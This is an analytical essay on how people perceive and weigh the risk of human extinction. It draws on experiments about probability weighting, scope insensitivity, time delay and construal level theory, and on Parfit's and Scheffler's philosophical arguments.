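The weighting function does not describe how people respond to the usual descriptions of human extinction. People know about extinction only from descriptions, so experiments with stated odds suggest that they should exaggerate its probability. But participants in those experiments read an exact probability immediately before making a choice. Most people who hear about nuclear war or an engineered pandemic hear how terrible it would be, without a number they trust or anything to decide.

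People have plenty of experience of years in which no existential catastrophe happened. Those years are a more misleading sample than the button clicks from which people learn the odds in laboratory experiments. In the laboratory, a minority of people see the rare event and become too worried about it, but nobody would survive extinction to react that way. People do experience lesser events, such as a pandemic or a nuclear near miss, which can serve as warnings, but only to people who see the connection.

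Safe years are good evidence against a high yearly risk, but they are much less useful for telling small risks apart. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 5%, the chance of getting through the roughly 80 years since 1945 without one would have been under 2%. With a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of 80 safe years is 45%, and with a risk of 0.1% it is 92%. Someone who initially thought 1% and 0.1% equally likely should therefore now think 0.1% only about twice as likely as 1%. That is not enough to conclude that the risk is negligible.

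When people have both a description of a risk and experience with it, the effect of the description may depend on how much experience they have. Yechiam, Rakow and Newell, in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, cite an experiment by Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) in which describing the odds increased the influence of rare events even on people with some experience, but had a larger effect on those with little. By that reasoning, a warning about a new technology should have more effect than a warning about nuclear weapons, which most people have lived with all their lives. Similarly, Hertwig and colleagues suggest that a parent who reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a routine vaccine may worry more than a doctor who knows the same figure but has given the vaccine many times without seeing a seizure.

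It is unclear how far this applies to extinction. Johnson called it an open question whether laboratory findings about experience hold when feedback arrives monthly or quarterly, as it does from a stockbroker. News about existential risks is slower and vaguer. Most plausibly, people exaggerate such a risk when a vivid description is fresh in their minds and go back to ignoring it as years pass without a catastrophe.

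### Can it be sensible to dwell on the worst outcome?

Exaggerating rare disasters may be a side effect of a sensible way of thinking. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, treat a decision as a series of imagined outcomes. Imagining each one takes time, so people can consider only a few. The researchers work out which outcomes are most worth imagining.

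Their first example is Russian roulette. Suppose surviving a round is worth 1 unit for the thrill and dying is worth minus a billion. A player who imagined death only as often as it would happen, one time in six, would need to imagine 51 rounds to be 99.99% sure of considering it. If an activity instead had a one in a million chance of killing the player, he or she would need to imagine nearly 700,000 outcomes to have even a 50% chance of considering death. In practice the player would never think of it and would go ahead, despite an expected loss of about 1,000 units.

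Lieder and colleagues show that it is better to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how extreme it is. That product is 1,000 for the one in a million disaster and at most 1 for everything else, so the player will almost certainly think of the disaster first. To correct for this bias, the player should give extreme outcomes less weight when averaging what they have imagined. The correction needs several imagined outcomes, because someone who pictures only the disaster has nothing to average it with and will put the loss at a billion units instead of 1,000. The researchers accept this error because unbiased guesses from so few outcomes would be worse, since nearly all of them would miss the disaster.

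An estimate that is a million times too high is good enough for turning down a pointless thrill, but it would be a terrible basis for a budget. A second version of the model, for choosing between two actions, does better. In this version, people imagine situations in proportion to their probability multiplied by the difference between the two actions' outcomes. Suppose a precaution that prevents the disaster costs 100 units. The disaster then scores 1,000 and the ordinary outcome 100, so someone who imagines a single situation will choose the precaution about ten times out of eleven. If the precaution costs 10,000 units, the scores are 1,000 and 10,000, and the same person will reject it about ten times out of eleven. Both are the right decision, so people can think about disasters more often than they happen without overspending on them.

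There is some evidence that people think this way. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people to estimate how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and kept the answers of the 78 who passed attention checks. The more extreme people considered an event, the more they tended to overestimate it (a rank correlation of 0.46). They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated moving home by about half. But murders also get far more news coverage than house moves, and earlier research had linked coverage to overestimation, so extremity may not be the only cause.

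The theory also helps to explain why experience can lead people either to exaggerate a small probability or to treat it as zero. In the model, an extreme event leaves a strong memory, so someone who has lived through one disaster will think of it often. People have no memory of a disaster that has never happened, so they have to imagine it from what they have read or heard.

The argument justifies giving extreme outcomes a large share of limited thought, but not believing that they are likelier than the evidence suggests. People who judge how common something is by how readily it comes to mind will make that mistake. The argument also doesn't help anyone who starts with the wrong probability. If someone thinks the chance of a disaster is one in a million when it is really one in a billion, they will dwell on it just as much as if they were right.

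Governments and research institutes have less excuse than a person making a quick decision for using a shortcut that trades accuracy for speed. They can spend months on a single risk and write down the probabilities of the outcomes they consider.

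## Does a worse outcome receive proportionately more weight?

If one disaster would kill ten times as many people as another and is equally likely, its expected loss is ten times as large. But people's concern grows much more slowly than the number of victims. A frightening outcome can also make them nearly indifferent to its probability.

### Electric shocks and side effects

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imaginary experiment. Some were told it carried a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others a chance of a $20 penalty. The table gives the median answers, which Cass Sunstein (2002) reports in *Probability Neglect*.

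| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a nearly certain penalty as an unlikely one, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid a nearly certain shock as an unlikely one. They would pay more to avoid the penalty than the shock when the outcome was nearly certain, but seven times as much to avoid the shock as the penalty when the chance was 1%.

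Rottenstreich and Hsee think the weighting function is more sharply curved for outcomes that arouse strong feelings, so people react strongly when such an outcome becomes possible but only weakly as it becomes more likely. Sunstein argues more broadly that when emotions are intense, people focus on how bad the outcome is and hardly consider its probability. He calls this probability neglect.

The evidence for this is mixed. In another experiment in the same paper, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Only 35% preferred the kiss when they were certain to get what they chose, but 70% did when they had just a 1% chance of getting it. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a slight difference in the opposite direction, with 51% preferring the kiss under certainty and 47% at a 1% chance. They did not repeat the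 shock experiment, but their result is a reason to trust that experiment less, since it tested the same idea. *A shocking experiment* (2007) used real shocks and found probability weights similar to those in earlier studies of money. But in *Money does not stink*, people responded less to probability when they faced real unpleasant smells than when they faced losing the sums they would have paid to avoid those smells.

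Money might also be easier to reason about, because people can multiply $20 by 1% but not a shock. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, tested this explanation with 82 students in Basel. Each student said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a medicine, such as fever or memory loss. They then made 44 choices between medicines and 44 matching choices between losses of money.

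Suppose a student would pay 15 francs to avoid fever and 20 to avoid diarrhoea. One medicine has a 15% chance of causing fever, and the other has a 10% chance of causing diarrhoea. The expected losses are 2.25 and 2 francs, so the second medicine is slightly better on average. A student who compares only the side effects, not their probabilities, will choose the first because fever is less bad. This student is following the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however likely that outcome is.

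Students made the same choice in the medical and money versions only 55% of the time. Prospect theory best described most students' choices about money, but many more students followed the minimax rule when choosing medicines. Printing each student's own valuation beside the side effect made no difference, so the lack of a number doesn't seem to cause the gap between medical and money choices. In *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, Philips, Pachur and colleagues told some students to choose as fast as they could. The gap did not widen, so a shortage of mental capacity doesn't seem to be the cause either.

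It is less certain that emotion is the cause, because students rated the side effects only slightly more upsetting than the matching monetary losses, 6.3 against 5.7 on a ten-point scale. People may simply think about illness differently from money. Suter and colleagues also designed most of the choices to make prospect theory and the minimax rule predict different answers, so the difference probably shows up less often in everyday medical decisions.

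People can also be insensitive to differences between small probabilities when they aren't frightened. Sunstein cites a study by Kunreuther and colleagues (2001) in which people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these figures, and a tiny probability is hard to judge with nothing to compare it to.

Sunstein tried to separate the effect of emotion from this general insensitivity. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, a tenfold increase in the risk raised the average answer from $71 to $194. When he described it as gruesome and intensely painful, the same increase raised the average from $133 to $241. The proportional rise was smaller in the gruesome version, as he had predicted, but the difference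 was not statistically significant. More clearly, the average rose far less than tenfold in both versions.

### What should the law do about fear?

Sunstein worries most about elected officials giving a frightened public the protection it demands. He thinks probability neglect helps explain why the American government set out to clean up abandoned waste sites after the Love Canal scandal without examining how likely the sites were to make anyone ill. He also sees it in the new rules that followed heavy publicity about shark attacks in 2001, when there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased.

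He argues that agencies that ignore probability may also be breaking the law. In 1980, the US Supreme Court held that the workplace safety regulator had to show a significant risk before restricting a carcinogen. It suggested that a one in a billion chance of cancer would be too small and that one in a thousand might be enough. In 1991, an appeals court struck down a ban on asbestos products. The environmental agency itself had estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over 13 years, at a cost of $128 million to $277 million.

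Sunstein wants specialists and cost-benefit analysis to limit how much public alarm influences regulation. But he doesn't think governments should disregard a fear just because it is exaggerated. Fear is unpleasant in itself, and it can stop people from flying or opening their post. If information fails to calm them, a cheap measure that visibly removes a tiny risk may be worth taking.

He also makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign a probability. There, he thinks it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. The existential risks whose probabilities are most disputed may fall under this exception, but the rule doesn't settle which option to choose if both acting and not acting could end in disaster. Sunstein makes the same objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against harms before they are proven.

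### Does a worse outcome also seem likelier?

Ignoring a probability is different from overestimating it. Someone who refuses to fly after a terrorist attack may know another attack is very unlikely but be unable to stop picturing it, or may believe attacks have become common. Sunstein distinguishes these mistakes but concedes that often it is hard to tell which one explains a person's behaviour.

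Some experiments hint that alarming dangers also seem more likely. In one that Sunstein describes, Sandman and colleagues (1998) told people about radiation from either nuclear waste or radon, a naturally occurring gas. When the stated risk was identical, people reported a much greater threat from nuclear waste. The type of hazard affected the perceived threat almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. But a "threat" can mean a likely harm or a severe one, and the hazards differed in how much outrage they provoked rather than in how much harm they did.

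Viscusi (1997) studied beliefs about risk more directly by giving people a high and a low estimate of the same risk, one from the government and the other from industry. People gave more weight to the higher estimate, whichever side it came from. But Viscusi did not vary the severity of the outcome, so the study doesn't show that a worse outcome would have raised their estimates further. The survey by Lieder and colleagues found that people overestimated extreme events more, but news coverage could explain that.

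If dread greatly inflated estimates of the chance of extinction, the public's estimates should be well above those of specialists. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that Americans gave a median estimate of 5% for the next hundred years. This was close to the 6% that experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament, though well above the superforecasters' 1%. The median in China was 15%. These estimates are easy to shift. In a separate experiment, Americans who had just taken a 10 to 15 minute course on multiplying probability by harm gave a median of 5%, compared with 12% for those who had not. The course didn't tell them that extinction was unlikely, so many people probably have no settled estimate.

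### More victims, but little more concern

Scope insensitivity means that people's concern rises much less than proportionately with the number of people harmed. A 1 in 100,000 risk of death means 2,000 expected deaths if 200 million people face it, and almost certainly none if only 100 do. Yet Sunstein cites criticism that the American waste clean-up programme looked at the risk to each exposed person and neglected how many people were exposed.

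Coleman and colleagues tested whether a comparison could make people more sensitive to scale. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction this century would have to be for governments and society to make reducing that risk their highest priority. The median answer was 20%. With 8 billion people alive, a 20% chance of extinction equals 1.6 billion expected deaths.

Half of the participants had first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people, so someone who required a 50% chance of disaster before prioritizing the city would, counting deaths alone, require only about a 0.006% chance of extinction. Answering the city question first lowered the median for extinction, but only to 9.5%.

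The comparison also had no detectable effect on what people wanted to spend resources on, even though it changed the probability they said they required. Participants rated extinction risks against healthcare, education and three other public concerns on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favoured reducing extinction risks. The average was 0.54 without the comparison and 0.64 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

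One proposed explanation for scope insensitivity is psychic numbing. On this view, concern depends on feeling, and sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so people understand a larger number without feeling the difference. The city experiment fits this explanation, since spelling out the scale changed the threshold participants stated but not their priorities. However, nobody measured what participants felt, so the result doesn't confirm it. Participants may also have kept their priorities because they had firm views about what governments should do first.

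Some experimental evidence suggests that feelings weaken people's response to quantity, but the effect looks small. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) found that value affected people's reactions less when they received music books than when they received cash. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one replication of this experiment, by Feldman and Tam in 2021, and records the outcome as mixed. The effect was in the same direction but about half the size, accounting for roughly 1% of the variation in answers instead of 2%.

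Extinction does not seem to produce the probability neglect that Sunstein describes. People who required a 20% chance of extinction before making it the top priority were considering the odds, and their threshold was very high. The death of everyone may be too abstract to frighten people the way a painful shock does, even though it is far worse.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between the first two or between the last two. He expected most people to choose the first two, since that difference involves far more deaths. He thought the difference between the last two was greater, because survivors could rebuild and humanity might have a very long future.

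In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked a version of this question as part of research with about 2,500 laypeople. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations of its own, and left the cause of the disaster unspecified. The lesser catastrophe killed 80% of people instead of 99%, to make recovery more plausible.

Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80% of people dying, and 100% dying. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the last two.

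Each person saw one of five versions. The first was the basic question. The second replaced the human deaths with zebra deaths, and the third replaced them with people becoming unable to have children. The fourth added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover from the lesser catastrophe but would have no future after extinction. The fifth said that unless everyone died, humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness, even if 80% had died first. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

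| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was right. Without a prompt, only about a fifth of the public shared his view. The reminder roughly doubled that share, and a clear majority shared his view when told the future would be very good. Most of the 71 people in the last column shared it without a prompt. They came from an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, and had named reducing that risk as their most important cause.

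The shares exclude people who ranked the outcomes differently, 17% of the British participants given the basic question and 22% of those given the reminder. These unequal exclusions don't explain the difference between the two groups. Even if none of the excluded people would have found extinction uniquely bad, the share of British participants who did would still have doubled with the reminder, from 19% to 39%.

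### Neglect of the future, or a different ethical view?

Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate deaths because they feel strongly for the victims, and overlook what happens afterwards. They included versions of the question about zebras and sterility to weaken that focus, and in Britain each version about doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. But both results have other possible explanations. People may care about zebras mainly as a species, so losing the last of them would matter more than losing most of them. The sterility version mentions children, which could bring future generations to mind. Its effect among Americans was also not statistically significant.

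The answers to the basic question are not evidence of scope insensitivity. The lesser catastrophe kills about 6.4 billion people, and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who cared equally about every living person and counted the deaths correctly would say that the first 6.4 billion made the greater difference. Unlike Parfit, this person leaves out people who have not been born yet.

People may have left out the future because they didn't think of it. Many changed their answer after a short reminder, and those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. When Coleman and colleagues showed Americans a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, the reasons they endorsed most strongly also concerned the future, including the loss of all human progress and the failure of a duty to protect future generations. But a reminder to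 consider one side of a question can also hint at the expected answer, so the doubling after the reminder may overstate how many people had forgotten the future.

Half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans who read the reminder still disagreed with Parfit, which an oversight does not explain. They may hold a different ethical view. Some moral theories treat extinction as bad only because of the suffering it would cause, and philosophers dispute whether creating future people has value. In another survey by Schubert and colleagues, participants were close to neutral on whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better, averaging 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

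Others may value the future but expect less of it than Parfit did. On average, people in that survey thought it would be only about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse. Being told to expect a world without war or sadness therefore gave many participants new information, and they could change their answer without changing their values. Schubert and colleagues reasonably caution that answers to the basic question may not be people's considered views. But a person who has thought about the long term and still cares most about the 6.4 billion has not miscalculated, and it would take a moral argument to persuade them otherwise.

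## How does distance in time change the weight given to a risk?

Forecasts of extinction often run to 2100, and people may worry less about a danger that far off than about one due next week. Delay could change the weight they give a risk in several ways. They may discount the outcome, which means counting a harm for less because it is further in the future. They may weigh its probability differently, so that a 2% chance of harm ten years from now influences them more, or less, than a 2% chance of harm today. They may also picture the event without the details that make a disaster frightening.

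Economists usually describe discounting with a yearly rate. At 3% a year, 100 deaths in 50 years' time count for as much as 23 deaths today. Some of that reduction may be pure time preference, which means counting a harm for less merely because it comes later, and some may be doubt about whether the harm will happen. Whether anyone should discount deaths is a separate, ethical question. But discounting can't explain all of delay's effects on people's choices, because it shrinks everything due on a given date by the same proportion. If people prefer one gamble when both pay out today and the other when both pay out in six months, the delay must have changed something besides the discount.

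### Long shots become more attractive

Delay does seem to make people more willing to pass up a likely small prize for a long shot at a large one. Savadori and Mittone (2015), in *Temporal Distance Reduces the Attractiveness of P-bets Compared to $-bets*, offered 84 students in Trento a choice between a 60% chance of €14 and a 2% chance of €400, both for real money. The likelier prize was worth €8.40 on average and the long shot €8. Half the students would play at the end of the session and the other half a month later. Most of those who played at the end of the session chose the 60% chance, but significantly fewer of those who had to wait a month did.

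In a second experiment, 200 students chose between the same gambles, to be played immediately or after two weeks, three months or six months. A two-week delay made no detectable difference to their choices, but a three-month delay did, and with a six-month delay the majority chose the 2% chance of €400. The effect was strongest at six months, although Savadori and Mittone had expected it to weaken at that point because students might find such a distant draw too abstract to imagine.

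Sagristano, Trope and Liberman (2002) asked people to rate 20 imaginary gambles and say how much they would bid to play each one. Some people considered playing soon and others in the distant future. Those considering the distant future gave higher ratings and bids to small chances of large prizes, and lower ones to large chances of small prizes. They gave more weight to the size of the prize and less to its probability.

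An older study by Nisan and Minkowich (1973) reported the opposite, with people preferring long shots when they would learn the result immediately and safer gambles when they had to wait a week. But several later studies agree with the Trento result, including one by Noussair and Wu (2006) that paid real cash. To find out which part of the decision changes, Abdellaoui, Diecidue and Öncüler (2011) asked people what guaranteed sum, paid on the same date as a gamble, would be just as good as the gamble. Delay had no detectable effect on how people valued the money, but it considerably changed how they weighed the probabilities.

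Abdellaoui and colleagues suggested that people expect less joy or disappointment from a distant result, and so react less emotionally to the odds. Savadori and Mittone found some support for this in two further experiments. A delay made students feel less positive about the safer gamble and less impressed by its 60% chance of winning, but it did not make €400 seem better. Drawing attention to the probabilities tended to reduce the effect of delay, while drawing attention to the prizes did not change it. However, the emotional explanation has a weak basis because it draws on Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment with a film star's kiss, which failed to replicate.

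### The prospect may fall through

Another explanation doesn't require anyone's feelings to change. *Risk in Time* (Epper and Fehr-Duda, 2019) starts from the fact that promised rewards sometimes never arrive, perhaps because the organiser disappears or the winner misses the flight to collect the prize. If a prospect has a probability *s* of surviving each period, its chance of surviving *t* periods is *s*^*t*. Somebody who hears of a chance *p* of winning after *t* periods therefore treats it as *p* × *s*^*t*.

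Reducing every probability by the same proportion would not change how people rank gambles if they weighed probabilities proportionally, but they don't. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The probabilities in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first, yet the larger prize became more popular. People mind a drop from certainty to 80% much more than a drop from 25% to 20%. In this model, delay has a similar effect because it makes even a guaranteed payment slightly uncertain.

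A researcher who observes these choices doesn't know that people are allowing for the prospect to fall through. The researcher sees that a guaranteed future payment has lost value and puts the loss down to impatience. Taking out that apparent impatience leaves an observed decision weight of

*w*(*p* × *s*^*t*) / *w*(*s*^*t*)

where *w* is the person's ordinary weighting function. Epper and Fehr-Duda illustrate their results with a function that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998, *w*(*p*) = exp(−β(−ln *p*)^α). The number α determines how far the weights depart from proportion, and β is 1 in the examples that follow.

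With α at 0.65, a 2% chance of winning a prize today has a weight of about 0.088. Suppose the prize is due later and there is a 10% chance that the whole prospect will lapse. The chance of winning falls to 1.8%, which has a weight of 0.085, about 4% less. A guaranteed payment due on the same date becomes a 90% chance, with a weight of 0.793, so it loses 21% of its value. Measured against that payment, the observed weight of the 2% chance is 0.085 / 0.793, or about 0.107. The delay therefore slightly lowers the value of the 2% chance but raises it relative to a guaranteed payment due on the same date.

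The effect on bad outcomes is the reverse. If someone has a 98% chance of a large payment and a 2% chance of a small one, the weight of the small payment is one minus the weight of the large one. Under the same assumptions, the weights are as follows.

| Chance that the prospect lapses | Weight of a 2% chance of the best outcome | Weight of a 2% chance of the worst stated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
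| 10% | 10.7% | 2.8% |
| 36% | 13.4% | 1.7% |

With no delay, the person gives the unlikely bad outcome, the small payment, almost four times the weight its probability warrants. When the chance of lapsing reaches 36%, the figure in Epper and Fehr-Duda's illustration, the small payment gets slightly less weight than its probability warrants. This is because getting nothing is now the worst outcome, which makes the small payment a middling one, and people give middling outcomes less weight than extreme ones.

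The model also implies that people who doubt a promised reward will arrive can look impatient even if they have no pure time preference. If someone thinks a promised payment has a 3% chance of falling through each year, its value under the same function drops by about 10% over the first year, 6% over the second and only 3% over the tenth. Many experiments have found that discount rates decline with delay in this way.

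### Earthquakes and single flights

Epper and Fehr-Duda use the model to explain why people often leave rare disasters uninsured but overpay for other insurance. In the 1950s and 1960s, vending machines in American airports sold life insurance for single flights, and passengers paid exorbitant premiums, yet many people who need ordinary life insurance never buy enough. The passenger will know the result within hours, while the holder of an ordinary policy expects to wait for decades. Earthquakes, too, strike at some unknown future date, so people tolerate the risk.

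The weight people give a risk depends on how they learn the outcome as well as how long they wait. If they follow the risk stage by stage, they may be disappointed at every stage, and in the model they then give the worst outcomes extra weight even over long periods. Epper and Fehr-Duda offer this as a reason why investors who can check share prices constantly are so cautious. By the same reasoning, people might give more weight to a danger that is in the news every week than to one that would arrive unannounced, although none of these studies tested that.

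The explanation for disaster insurance is less convincing than the one for gambles. An earthquake policy usually covers a single year, so the relevant delay is at most twelve months. Players in the farming game did not insure against the rarest hazard even though they learned the result almost at once, so people can neglect a disaster even without a delay. The effect of delay may also be too small. In an earlier experiment, Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin (2011) estimated a survival probability of 97% a year or higher, which means a prospect has at most a 3% chance of lapsing within a year.

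Even a 10% chance of lapsing would hardly alter the choice that the Trento students faced. With the function used above, someone who is undecided between the two gambles today must value €400 about 5.9 times as highly as €14. After the delay, a ratio of 5.7 is enough. Only people who were nearly undecided would switch, yet a six-month delay changed the majority's choice. The model predicts a shift in the right direction, but at 10% the shift is too small, so either the students seriously doubted that they would ever play or something else also affected their choice. Researchers also disagree about whether the model is useful for delayed gambles. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) argued that probability weighting could not explain their own results on risky future payments, and Epper and Fehr-Duda replied that it explained them better than the alternatives.

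Extinction fits the model even less well. Epper and Fehr-Duda state the model for payoffs of zero or more, with "something went wrong" as the worst case. Delay reduces the weight of an unlikely bad outcome because this worse case displaces it, but for most people nothing is worse than everybody dying. The model also assumes that it is always bad when an expected outcome fails to happen, whereas it is good news when a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen.

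### Does distance make events more abstract?

Construal level theory is the most influential account of how people picture remote events. According to Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, people measure distance from themselves, here and now. An event can be distant because it is far away in time or space, happens to people unlike oneself, or is unlikely. The theory predicts that the more distant an event is in any of these ways, the more abstractly people think about it. A year before a friend's wedding, for example, people think about love and celebration, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

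Sagristano and colleagues explained their gambles with this theory. They regarded the size of a prize as a gamble's central feature and the odds as a detail, so distance should make the prize more important and the odds less so. The theory's predictions are unclear for extinction, which is both unlikely and, for most people, remote. Somebody could cite the theory to explain why a small chance of extinction in 2090 worries people *more* than the same chance next year, because distance makes them attend to the outcome and forget the odds, or why it worries them less, because distance strips the event of frightening detail.

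There is now strong evidence that any effect of distance on abstraction is small. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) tested the theory's basic claim on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, with 78 laboratories taking part. They randomly assigned each person to one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance.

The experiment on time repeated one that Liberman and Trope published in 1998. Participants imagined doing 19 everyday things, either tomorrow or next year, and chose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for instance, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The second description is more abstract because it gives the purpose of the action instead of the method. People who imagined tomorrow chose an average of 9.09 abstract descriptions, and people who imagined next year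 chose 9.41.

Researchers often express such a gap as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. In the new experiment, *d* was 0.08, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.16. In the original it was 0.92, but only 32 people took part. Calderon and colleagues calculate that a study would need 4,927 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as theirs, while the median study in the field had 70.

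The experiment on likelihood bears more directly on rare disasters. Participants imagined helping a friend move house if the friend got a new job, which had either a 95% or a 5% chance of happening. They then chose descriptions for nine activities. Those told the chance was 5% chose 4.62 abstract descriptions on average, compared with 4.53 for those told it was 95%. The difference was indistinguishable from zero (*d* = 0.03). Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already failed twice to find the effect of likelihood, with 115 and 120 participants, compared with 20 and 34 in the original experiments.

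The problem probably extends beyond this one measure of abstraction. The *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference, repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was well below those in the published studies. Calderon and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of the older literature by Maier and colleagues (2024), which put the average effect of distance on abstraction near zero after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

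### The reply to the failed replications

Defenders of the theory answered Calderon and colleagues in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They argue that the project included many inattentive participants and people who were not native speakers of the study's language. They also object that some translations changed the meaning of the materials and that some scenarios were confusing or suggested distance only weakly. They report that their reanalysis of part of the data and a new replication both show an effect of distance in time.

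Inattention was common in the experiment on time, where 21.5% of participants could not say afterwards when the activities were supposed to take place. But when Calderon and colleagues repeated their analysis without those people, *d* was still 0.08. The critics have a better point about how the project checked that its scenarios created a sense of distance. Each person rated a scenario from an experiment they had not taken part in. They rated "next year" as much further away than "tomorrow", but this doesn't show that participants in the experiments kept that distance in mind while they chose between descriptions.

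An earlier experiment suggests that it may matter whether they do. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood (2021), in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, had students enter the date either one day or one year ahead and spend a minute imagining their lives then. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance and excluded anyone who entered the wrong date or later misremembered the period. Among the remaining 485 students, those who imagined the next year chose 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25 on average, compared with 12.60 for those who imagined the next day. The difference gives a *d* of 0.28, which is less than a third of the original figure but over three times the multi-laboratory project's.

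Sánchez and colleagues also list an unpublished study of 897 people by Bar-Anan (2009) that found a small effect opposite to the one predicted. But the preprint *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* reports an effect of time when the same people consider both near and distant events, a design that can detect smaller differences. These results are consistent with people thinking slightly more abstractly about the distant future, particularly when they make an effort to imagine it. The evidence that people think more abstractly about unlikely events is much weaker, since the defenders' reanalysis and new replication both concern time. There is little reason to think that this is why people ignore unlikely disasters.

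Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, raises concerns about the project's design and measurements, and urges psychologists not to treat such results as simply the success or failure of a theory. That is reasonable, but a theory meant to describe a basic process of human thought should also predict when the process will produce an effect large enough to notice.

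Calderon and colleagues' results remove one explanation for why delay makes long shots more attractive, but they don't undermine the finding itself. Their study tested how people describe activities, not how they gamble, and the Trento students' choices are evidence for the finding whatever explains them.

### From months to decades

Most of this evidence concerns possible gains over weeks or months, so extending it to catastrophes decades away is conjecture. A student who chooses a 2% chance of €400 in six months has shown a greater willingness to bet on long shots, but we can't infer from this whether the student would worry more or less about a 2% chance of disaster in 60 years.

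Distance in time may affect losses differently from gains. Lovallo and Kahneman (2000) found that the more attractive people considered a gamble, the more willing they were to wait for the result, apparently because they enjoyed looking forward to it. People waiting for something bad may dread it instead, and dread could keep a distant danger in mind when they would have stopped thinking about a distant prize.

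Unlike a lottery draw, extinction has no set date. A chance of extinction by 2100 covers every year before then, so someone who hears it as a prediction about 2100 will treat the whole risk as distant, even though part of it may fall within the next few years.

Many of today's adults will be dead by 2100, so they may also give a later catastrophe less weight out of self-interest, because they don't expect to suffer it. That discount reflects the length of a human life rather than a distorted view of time. To find out whether people care about the date of extinction for other reasons, we have to consider an extinction that happens after their deaths.

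### Why doesn't the death of the sun upset people?

In *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2013) asks you to suppose you learn that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. Your own life would be no shorter, yet Scheffler expects that you would be horrified and would lose interest in much of what you do. Research into a cure for cancer would seem pointless if nobody would be alive to benefit, and even writing a novel or studying history might lose some of its appeal.

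Part of that horror would be grief for the people the asteroid kills. To set this grief aside, Scheffler borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile but everyone already alive lives out a normal life. He conjectures that despair and apathy would still be widespread, and infers that people depend far more than they realise on others living after them, including strangers. He offers no survey to support the conjecture, and the reaction may be less common than he thinks, since fewer than half of Schubert and colleagues' participants found extinction through sterility uniquely bad.

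Anyone who has learned some astronomy knows that life on Earth will end. The sun will exhaust the hydrogen in its core in about five billion years, and it will make the planet uninhabitable long before that. Hardly anyone abandons cancer research because of this. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the young Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart, and the audience laughs at him. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks why the end of humanity would be so devastating if it were near, when a distant end seems not to matter.

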